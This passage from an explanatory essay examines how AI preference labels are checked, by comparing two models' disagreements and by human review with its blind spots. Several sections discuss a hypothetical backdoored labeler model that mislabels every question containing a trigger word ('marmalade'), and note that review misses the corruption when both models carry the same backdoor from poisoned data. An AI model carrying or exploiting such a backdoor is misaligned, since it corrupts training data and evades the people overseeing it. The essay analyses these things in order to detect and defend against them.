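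Yi tested the method on one page with about 380 fields. The models got between 4% and 14% of the words wrong. After all the human corrections, 0.3% were wrong. The second round was useful partly because people make careless mistakes. One reviewer had accidentally left an entire entry blank. This was a small test, and the final reviewer had also worked on the first round. Across 13,595 fields from more pages, the models agreed on over 85%, so people only had to look at the rest.

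The method relies on the two models making different mistakes. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂ and their errors are independent, then

chance that both are wrong = ε₁ × ε₂.

Yi multiplies 8.7% by 4.4% and estimates that fewer than 1 in 250 of the accepted fields will contain an error. Those are error rates for words, and a field can contain several words, so the true rate may be higher. But two models that misread an address will often misread it differently, and the system will detect the mismatch. Preference labels lack this protection because there are only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

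Reviewing only the pairs on which two models disagree would work very well for preference labels if the models' errors were independent. Suppose both models are 99% accurate. In 1,000 pairs, they would disagree on about 20, and the original labeler would be wrong on about half of those. The review would take ten minutes instead of more than eight hours, and with errors this common, the low-prevalence effect would hardly matter. The results would be much worse if the second model repeated some of the labeler's mistakes.

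| Labeler's errors that the second model repeats | Pairs a person sees | Wrong labels among them | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 20 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 15 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

The fourth column assumes that the reviewer catches 93% of the wrong labels, the hit rate in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment when half the displays contained a target. When targets were rare, the hit rate was 70%, and at that rate someone who read all 1,000 pairs would catch seven errors. Reading every pair therefore catches more errors than using the second model if that model repeats more than about a quarter of the labeler's mistakes, but it takes far longer.

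The reviewer can't tell from the disagreements which row describes their situation, because about half the labels they see are wrong in every row. The only visible difference is the number of disagreements, and a drop might also mean that the models had improved. Yi proposes that people check a random sample of the labels the models agree on. This is sensible, but errors in that sample will be rare, so reviewers are again likely to miss them and will need a large sample to find many.

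When Gao and colleagues chose sentences for people to label again, they picked about two on which the model and the original annotator disagreed for every one on which the two agreed. Reviewers therefore saw some cases in which both might have made the same mistake.

Reviewing disagreements can also reveal a trigger if the second model doesn't respond to it. In the batch of 100,000 cooking questions, the tampered labeler gets all 100 marmalade questions wrong. An untampered second model with 99% accuracy would disagree with it on about 99 of those and on about 1,980 other questions. Reading all the disagreements would take about 17 hours, as long as the random spot-check of 2,000 labels, but the reviewer would see about 99 corrupted labels instead of about two.

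Software could find this pattern by counting words, before anyone had read a pair. If marmalade questions were no more likely than others to cause disagreement, there would be only about two among the roughly 2,080 disagreements, so a word that appeared 99 times would be easy to spot. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per AI label, the second set of labels would cost under $1,000.

Real preference labels would give a weaker signal, because models also differ on close calls. If the second model disagreed with 10% of correct labels, there would be about 10,000 disagreements, and reading them all would take more than 80 hours. But about 90 would still concern marmalade, nine times as many as we would expect by chance, so counting how often each word appears should work. A writing style would be harder to find as a trigger this way, since the software would need to measure style.

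The check fails if both models have the same backdoor. This could happen if both learned from the same poisoned preference data or web pages. The models would then agree on marmalade, so the corrupted labels would never reach a reviewer. Using models from different companies makes a shared backdoor less likely but can't rule it out.

### Mistakes that people and models share

People can share a model's blind spots too. Suppose a user asks about keeping goldfish, and one answer repeats the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The model may have picked up the myth from the web and the reviewer may have heard it at school, so both might prefer that answer. Judging first wouldn't help the reviewer, because they would choose the wrong answer on their own.

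Some errors typical of models are hard for people to notice. In the study by Beck and colleagues, the wrong emissions figures imitated language models' mistakes, and workers caught only 31% of those that broke the rules. This low rate doesn't show that the workers would have made the same mistakes themselves.

Shared blind spots limit how much a company gains by adding reviewers. Let g be the share of wrong labels that look right to everyone, and let r be each reviewer's chance of catching any other wrong label. If k reviewers work separately, the chance that at least one of them catches a given error is

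(1 − g) × [1 − (1 − r)^k].

The table compares two groups of reviewers who each catch 60% of errors on their own.

| Number of reviewers | No shared blind spots | 30% of errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |

Adding a third reviewer raises the detection rate by about 10 percentage points if the reviewers have no shared blind spots, but by only about one point if all reviewers miss the same 30% of errors. In the second case, no number of similar reviewers could raise the rate above 70%. A company that measured only one reviewer's performance couldn't tell the two groups of reviewers apart.

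In this case, it helps to check the labels with someone or something free of the misunderstanding. An experienced jam maker might catch a marmalade error that others miss, and a reviewer who has to look up each factual claim might discover that goldfish remember things for months. Yi's method sends the last disagreements to a specialist for a similar reason, although specialists can't correct errors that never reach them.

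### Tracking time and rotating tasks

Companies can also monitor reviewers, for example by recording how long they spend on each pair. This would identify someone who accepts a label three seconds after opening two long answers. It is less useful for finding the errors a conscientious reviewer missed, because the workers in the emissions study spent almost the same time on wrong values as on correct ones.

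Forcing people to take longer hasn't solved the problem either. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the low-prevalence effect remained when Wolfe and colleagues made people wait before answering. It also remained when researchers showed half of each display at a time, or used eye-tracking to show people which parts they hadn't yet looked at. A minimum reading time might stop reviewers from clicking through a batch, but they could spend that time thinking about something else.

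The same article describes an experiment by Miyazaki in which people found more targets when a camera was recording them. They still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, and the gap was about as large as it was without the camera. So monitoring might make people try harder, but they might still miss rare errors more often than common ones. But a log of reading times is less noticeable than a camera, and a reviewer who knows about the log can just leave a pair open for longer.

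There is less evidence about rotating reviewers between tasks. Breaks made mammogram readers more willing to recall women, and a change of task might also make label reviewers more willing to object. But the labeler's errors would be just as rare when the reviewers returned. Reviewers who switch often may also forget the rules for each task, which would make difficult errors even harder to catch. An experiment could give the same labels to reviewers who spend a whole day on one kind of label and to others who switch every half hour.

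Rotating reviewers could also make a trigger harder to discover. One person who reviews cooking questions all week might remember that the label on the last question mentioning marmalade was also wrong. If ten people take turns, each may see only one such error. A shared record of every objection and its question would let software count the words in those questions across all ten reviewers. The count would still depend on how many corrupted labels they had caught, and a random sample of 2,000 labels from the cooking batch would usually contain only one or two corrupted ones.
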